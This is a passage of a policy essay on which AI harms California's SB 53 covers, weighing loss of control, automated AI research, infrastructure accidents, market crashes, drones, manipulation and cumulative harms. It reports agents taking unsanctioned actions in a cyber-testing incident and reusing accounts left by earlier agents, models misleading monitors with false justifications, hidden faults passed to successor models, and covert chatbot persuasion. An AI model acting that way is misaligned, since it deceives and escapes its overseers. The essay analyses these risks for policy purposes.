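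Better monitoring may not be enough for long. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. Monitoring often relies on reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that monitoring becomes harder when a model gives invalid justifications for its actions, because an attack can then look like an honest misunderstanding.

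Kapoor and his co-authors call societal resilience the most neglected defense. Backups, manual controls and alert maintainers limit the damage whatever the cause, as the volunteer who refused the malicious code did. Resilience is a good answer to failures that resemble ordinary cyberattacks, but it is less convincing against Christiano's scenario, in which AI systems would work to defeat each defense. It helps most if the systems are not much better at planning than the people who resist them.

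Modest differences on each premise can produce very different conclusions. Someone who gives each of the five premises an 85 percent chance, assuming the previous ones hold, ends up with a 44 percent chance of catastrophe, while someone who gives each 40 percent ends up with 1 percent. The same incident could make both slightly more worried without bringing them much closer to agreement.

An out-of-control agent could also pass SB 53's thresholds without superintelligence or a takeover if it disrupted a critical network. Christiano's numbers do not measure this smaller risk, and the objections to the takeover scenario do not rule it out.

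### Automated AI research as an amplifier

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to design and train better AI systems. It doesn't hurt anyone directly, so it cannot cross a harm threshold by itself. Anthropic's June 2026 framework lists it as a risk because it "could accelerate or amplify" biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but SB 53 does not list it.

The main reason is that if AI speeds up research, models that can help with a weapon or run a cyberattack will arrive sooner, and so will cheaper copies of them. For example, if hospitals need nine months to prepare for a new hacking ability, and criminals get it after six months instead of 12, the hospitals are exposed for three months.

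Automated research also affects three of the premises about loss of control. Models that do AI research make their successors more capable. They need access to code, computing power and perhaps the training of the next model, which gives them opportunities that few other users have. And as they do more of the work, people have less time to check it. A model with a hidden fault could pass it on to its successor, or build a successor that conceals it better.

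Christiano expects AI to speed up AI progress, according to *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Nichols, 2026). He wants developers to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he told Patel, China could steal a superintelligent system while it was still developing, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Patel also reports that Christiano thinks no existing method has a better than even chance of keeping such a system under control. The hope is that AI will solve this control problem during the same burst of research that creates it.

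Amplification can work in both directions, since the same tools could speed up work on safeguards, vaccines and software repairs. Whether the total risk rises depends on whether dangerous abilities spread faster than defenses, which often have to wait for people to install, approve or manufacture something. Kapoor and his co-authors take automated research seriously but do not assume that it leads to superintelligence. They emphasize the slow pace of human institutions, which is reassuring about how quickly AI will transform the economy but less so about safety, because the institutions that must prepare are slow for the same reasons.

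Faster research that amplifies other risks is hard to address with a law that depends on thresholds. No single incident shows when research has become too fast, and the resulting harm would appear later, as an attack or a loss of control. Under SB 53, the state would most naturally learn about the acceleration from developers' confidential summaries of risk from internal use.

### Why base rates help little

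No AI takeover has ever happened, and no loss of control has caused deaths on the statutory scale. This is weak evidence that neither will happen, because the record is short and agents that can attack a company unaided are very new. The years before any model could do this provide almost no evidence about the risk now that some can.

Counts of smaller incidents are more useful but hard to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent), and the other six models did so in one of their 79 runs (about 1 percent). Neither figure estimates the rate in ordinary use, where safeguards are on and few people ask for hacking. The runs were also not fully independent, because some agents found and reused accounts left by earlier agents.

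Wider searches suggest that serious cases are rare but not unique. After its July disclosures, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The search found the four incidents that the company already knew about and no others as severe. It depended on one Claude model recognizing misconduct by another, and it could not cover other companies. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major developers in which agents clearly violated people's intentions.

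Even a perfect count of incidents would not show how often a small incident grows into a large one, which is the most important number. Thousands of deadly terrorist attacks give researchers enough data to estimate how much rarer attacks become as the death toll rises. The known AI incidents have caused almost no measurable harm, so they cannot support a similar estimate, and neither can RAND's war games.

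METR has proposed that AI companies log these incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, much as airlines learn from near misses. The logs would show whether agents are evading control more often and whether people are catching them sooner, giving regulators better evidence about the second and fourth premises.

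## Scenarios the definitions leave out

A model can do great damage without helping anyone build a weapon, committing a crime or escaping control. It might make a mistake while running part of a power grid, or sell bonds at the same time as every other model. State legislators knew about several of these dangers, but SB 53 does not require developers to assess them as catastrophic risks, however much damage they could cause.

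### Errors in critical systems

A catastrophic accident can happen without an attacker when an operator gives an AI system authority over something dangerous, the system makes an error, and the people and backup devices that should catch the error miss it. The risk is greater with general-purpose models because thousands of organizations may rely on the same one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that a flaw in one of a few widely used models could cause failures throughout healthcare or finance.

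No known accident involving a general-purpose model has come close to either threshold, so the evidence of how much harm one could do comes from older automation. In August 2003, a software fault silenced the alarms in an Ohio utility's control room. Operators did not realize that power lines were failing, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity. Official estimates put the American cost at $4 billion to $10 billion. Much of that was lost business, which may not count under SB 53. But the researchers Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell later estimated that the blackout led to about 90 extra deaths in New York City alone.

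In 2018 and 2019, software on two Boeing 737 MAX airliners responded to faulty sensor readings by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The crashes killed 189 and 157 people, so each alone passed the casualty threshold.

Medical errors usually harm people one at a time, which makes them harder to notice. In 2021 Wong and colleagues tested a program that many American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. At the University of Michigan's hospital, it missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis. Doctors recognized many of those cases themselves, so it is hard to estimate deaths from that figure. But the study shows that a widely used program can perform badly for years before outsiders measure it.

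The likelihood of such an accident depends on how often the model errs and how often backups fail. In a hypothetical case, a model makes a million safety-critical decisions a year, 1,000 at each of 1,000 sites. If one decision in 100,000 is wrong and backups miss one error in 100, an uncaught error happens about once in ten years. Human operators who erred twice as often would cause twice as many uncaught errors, so replacing them with the model would make accidents rarer. But the worst accidents could be larger, because if the model fails only in unusual conditions, such as an extreme heat wave, many sites could fail on the same day.

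SB 53 probably omits such accidents because the committee justified its list by the expert knowledge that each item once required, a criterion that doesn't apply to accidents. An error would meet the definition only if it involved something more, such as a model that kept running after its operator told it to stop.

This is odd because when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he complained that it did not consider whether a company used a system in "high-risk environments" or for critical decisions, and SB 53 does not consider this either.

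### AI systems that all sell at once

Carpenter and colleagues list an AI-triggered financial meltdown among the catastrophes governments should prepare for, but they do not estimate its size. The usual account is that many firms come to rely on the same few models, so they react to news in the same way and sell at the same time. Falling prices then force other investors to sell, especially those who have borrowed money.

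Markets have already behaved like this without advanced AI. On May 6, 2010, automated trading contributed to a fall that erased nearly $1 trillion in US share value within minutes, most of which returned within half an hour. In September 2022, British pension funds with similar borrowing strategies had to sell government bonds at the same time, and the Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of them to stop falling prices from forcing more sales.

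SB 53 would not count the share losses of 2010. The bond losses of 2022 might pass the damage test, but they would still fall outside the law because a model that sells its owner's bonds has not stolen anything or evaded anyone's control.

It is unclear whether AI would make such crashes more likely. In 2025 Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists at the Federal Reserve, had language models play a trading game that earlier researchers had given to finance professionals. The models relied more on their own information and followed the crowd less than the professionals had. This suggests that AI trading might be somewhat less prone to panic, but copies of the same model at different firms could still reach the same wrong conclusion from the same information, without imitating each other.

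Legislators excluded share value to meet industry objections and gave no reason for leaving out the rest. One likely reason is that financial regulators already have tools for dealing with market losses. Exchanges pause trading after steep falls, and banks must hold capital against losses. A $1 billion threshold would also be very low for a market where investors lose far more on an ordinary bad day.

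### Armed drones and ordinary explosives

Drone attacks can cross either threshold with little help from AI. In October 2023, drones carrying explosives struck a graduation ceremony at a military academy in Homs, Syria, killing 89 people by the Syrian government's count. Nobody claimed responsibility. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with 117 drones it had smuggled into the country. Ukraine estimated the damage at $7 billion, though outside estimates of the number of aircraft destroyed were much lower than its own.

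Ukraine said each of its 117 drones had its own operator. Drones that found their own targets would need far fewer people, and jamming their radio signals would not stop them. With them, a small group could mount an attack that now takes a large organization. The group would still need the drones, the explosives and a way to avoid notice. No private group appears to have carried out a confirmed mass killing with fully autonomous drones.

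The committee's analysis mentions autonomous weapons only in a footnote, which explains that the International AI Safety Report did not address them because they are typically narrow systems built for one purpose. SB 53 also excludes such systems because they are not general-purpose. But if a general-purpose model chose victims and attacked them unsupervised, its conduct could count as murder. A court would have to decide whether the person who launched the drones was providing meaningful oversight.

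Help with planning attacks is a wider gap, because SB 53 does not list expert-level assistance with conventional weapons. The 1995 Oklahoma City truck bomb killed 168 people, more than three times the threshold.

This omission is easier to defend than most on the grounds that AI adds little risk. Bombers have long succeeded without AI, and much of the information they need is public. A soldier who blew up a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives, according to the police, but the blast caused only minor injuries to other people. The case shows that attackers use chatbots for this purpose, but it doesn't show that he needed ChatGPT's help.

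### Large-scale manipulation

The committee emphasized manipulation in its account of the risks. It described a secret experiment on Reddit in which chatbots posed as real people to change users' minds, including one that claimed to be a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter. It also quoted Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who fears that people surrounded by persuasive AI will no longer know whom to trust or be able to solve problems together.

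Two experiments published in 2026 give very different impressions of this danger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with unusually persuasive people, including 56 elite debaters. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. They moved listeners' opinions by 8.3 percentage points compared with a chat on a neutral topic, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more.

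The models had the advantage because they wrote more, about 294 words per reply compared with 54 for the debaters. They also answered almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters they had coached. In a separate test with real money, AI raised more than three times as much for a children's charity as professional canvassers did.

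These participants had agreed to a conversation in which someone would try to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion by a chatbot that people were using for their own purposes. They gave 3,160 American voters a general assistant they had built. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation.

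The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no version of the question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The main obstacle to covert persuasion was that the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the group had heard it mention the subject. The researchers then added economic news and topic suggestions to the app, and the share rose to 60 percent.

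Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. Even if the entire effect fell on the 60 percent, it would average about 0.057 standard deviations among them, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much influence, and that open persuasion would be easier to regulate and more likely to drive customers away.

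Their result is good evidence against the fear that a popular chatbot could secretly reshape public opinion, but it covers only one policy, which most voters rarely think about. The estimate of 1 point is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7, and a shift of 2 or 3 points could decide a close election. The experiment did not test fake accounts on social media, forged videos or an attempt to deceive one important official. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the related possibility that a model with bad aims could persuade the people who check it.

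Even very successful persuasion rarely leads directly to injuries or lost property, but it could cause them through panic or violence. In 2018, false rumors about child kidnappers, spread largely through WhatsApp, led mobs in India to kill at least 20 people in many separate attacks. In April 2013, hackers used a news agency's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and US shares briefly lost about $136 billion. A model could have written either falsehood, though both spread without one. SB 53 would probably not count the killings, because it requires a single incident, and it does not count losses in share value.

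A law against manipulation would also require officials to decide which persuasion is harmful. It is difficult to give a government that power where the constitution strongly protects speech. The committee did not give this reason, but it is probably the best one for leaving manipulation off an American list.

### Deaths and losses that add up

Some harms are large only when many separate cases are added up. Families have sued AI companies over the suicides of people who had confided in chatbots, and some allege that the chatbot encouraged the suicide. SB 53 doesn't list harmful conversation, and it doesn't count separate deaths together toward its threshold.

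Many people are at risk. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that was about 1.2 million people a week. This is not evidence that ChatGPT harmed them, since people in distress will naturally talk about their distress, and a good answer may save a life.

National statistics cannot settle the question either. About 49,000 people a year die by suicide in the United States. If chatbots raised that number by 0.2 percent, they would cause about 98 more deaths a year, nearly twice SB 53's threshold. Nobody could detect an increase or reduction that small in the national total.

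Fraud losses are easier to count. Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2024, in 859,532 complaints. At that average of about $19,000 each, it would take more than 50,000 complaints to reach $1 billion. In one of the largest known frauds using AI-generated video, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues. It would take forty frauds of that size to reach $1 billion.

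The FBI's total does not show how much of the loss AI caused. But AI can remove one limit on fraud, which is the need for people to talk to victims. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that scammers could use persuasive models to do this instead, and their charity experiment shows that such models can persuade people to give money.

Mass fraud comes closer to SB 53's definition than the other harms in this section. The law lists theft "by false pretense" if a model commits it without meaningful human oversight. Fraud against 100,000 people by an unsupervised model would meet this conduct test, and only the single-incident rule would exclude it. The July 2025 draft's wider wording would probably have included such fraud, and legislators do not seem to have explained why they narrowed the wording.

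### Two wider definitions

In June 2026, Representative Bob Latta (2026) proposed a broader American definition in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, an addition to the annual defense bill. Its list of AI security risks includes disruption of critical infrastructure, or loss of operational control over it, that is "reasonably likely to result in a significant impact" on security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

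This wording covers accidents as well as attacks. It sets no minimum number of victims or dollar amount, and it does not require the harm to come from a single incident. The list does not include manipulation. The amendment does not define critical infrastructure, but the federal government ordinarily uses the term to include financial services, hospitals and transport, so even a market crash might qualify if it stopped banks or exchanges from working.

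Latta could word his amendment broadly because it imposes no safety duties. It would let AI companies share information about these risks without breaking antitrust law. They could also agree to delay or limit a model if they first notified the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators pursued their own exemption.

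A broad definition creates a different problem here. Covering more risks gives competitors more excuses to cooperate, and an agreement to hold back new products could protect their profits as well as the public. The amendment tries to limit this by making companies prove that they acted in good faith and letting the government ask a court to stop them.

The European Union goes further and imposes duties on developers. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. Companies that sign the code must always assess this risk. The definition emphasizes long conversations and people who cannot tell that anyone is influencing them, which is close to what Velez and colleagues tested. Their result is a reason for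 developers to rate covert persuasion by chatbots lower than open persuasion, but the code would still require an assessment.

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that companies must also look for risks beyond the four that the code names. The code suggests examples, including major accidents and risks to critical infrastructure, economic security and public mental health. This duty is weaker than the one for manipulation, because a developer could examine these and conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind.

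| Harm | SB 53 | Latta's amendment | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident in a power grid or hospital | Not listed | Covered if the impact is likely to be significant | Developers must consider it |
| Financial crash | Not listed | Perhaps, if it disrupts banks or exchanges | Developers must consider it |
| Attack with armed drones | Only as a crime by an unsupervised frontier model | Only if it disrupts infrastructure | Developers must consider public security |
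| Mass manipulation | Not listed | Not covered | Developers must always assess it |
| Many separate deaths or frauds | Not added together | Mostly not covered | Each death that a model led to is reportable |

### Whether the list should be longer

American legislators have instead moved from SB 1047's broad definition to a narrower one, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. SB 1047's final clause, on other grave harms, might have covered a disastrous accident, but no state has enacted anything similar. CSIS also finds that the most burdensome proposals failed while more modest ones became law, which is a practical argument for a short list of harms.

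A better argument for a short list is that developers need to know what to do. A developer can hire biologists to test whether a model gives dangerous advice about pathogens, but it cannot test every power station, bank and clinic that might use the model, and the companies that run them know far more about their own backup systems. A duty to assess every possible accident could produce hundreds of pages of vague warnings and distract the few people who understand the worst dangers.

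This objection is persuasive for mistakes at a single site but less so for mistakes that many sites share. If the same model fails in 500 hospitals, each hospital may see one strange case, while the developer can see the pattern and correct the fault everywhere. A narrower duty would answer much of the objection by requiring developers to disclose how their models fail in critical uses, but not to predict what would happen at each site.

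A second reason for a short list is to reserve it for harms that are severe and hard to reverse, as Anthropic's June 2026 framework does. Blackouts end and engineers learn from them, and aviation became very safe largely because investigators studied one crash after another. But the statutory threshold is 50 people, far below the scale of a worldwide epidemic, and death is as irreversible in an accident as in an attack. Ordinary technical failures also have a much longer record of causing harm at that scale than biological attacks by private groups.

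Past accidents do not prove that accidents are the larger AI risk. Neither the 2003 blackout nor the 737 MAX crashes involved a frontier model, and automation has also prevented many accidents. The marginal risk depends on whether adding AI makes serious failures more or less common, which almost nobody has measured. Critics of the short list can fairly reply that the evidence on AI-assisted epidemics is also incomplete, and legislators included that scenario anyway.

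Supporters also point out that other laws deal with the remaining harms. Aviation, medicine and finance have their own regulators, fraud is a crime, and injured people can sue. A law written for one problem can be more precise than a general catastrophe law. In 2025, California passed a separate law, SB 243, that requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

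The coverage is uneven, though. Sector regulators mostly supervise the company that uses a model and may have no authority over its developer. Lawsuits come after the harm, and a victim of a small fraud will seldom find it worthwhile to sue. When the damage is spread over 100,000 people, each case may be too small for anyone to investigate the model behind it.

The right length for the list depends partly on how the law uses it. If officials can block a model because of a listed scenario, the list should be short, or they could stop almost any product by imagining an accident. Reporting is less drastic, so it can cover more. The EU code works roughly this way. It names four risks that always need a full assessment and requires companies to report a much wider set of incidents. According to CSIS, companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days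 to report a death.

Even wide reporting works poorly for harms that build up slowly, because someone has to connect each event to a model. A family may not know what a relative told a chatbot, and a fraud victim rarely knows which software wrote the messages. Data from the developers could help. In July 2026 the European Commission's AI Office discussed using information about how people use models to monitor risks after release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Such monitoring could reveal a pattern that no single report would show, but it would also mean examining some very private conversations.
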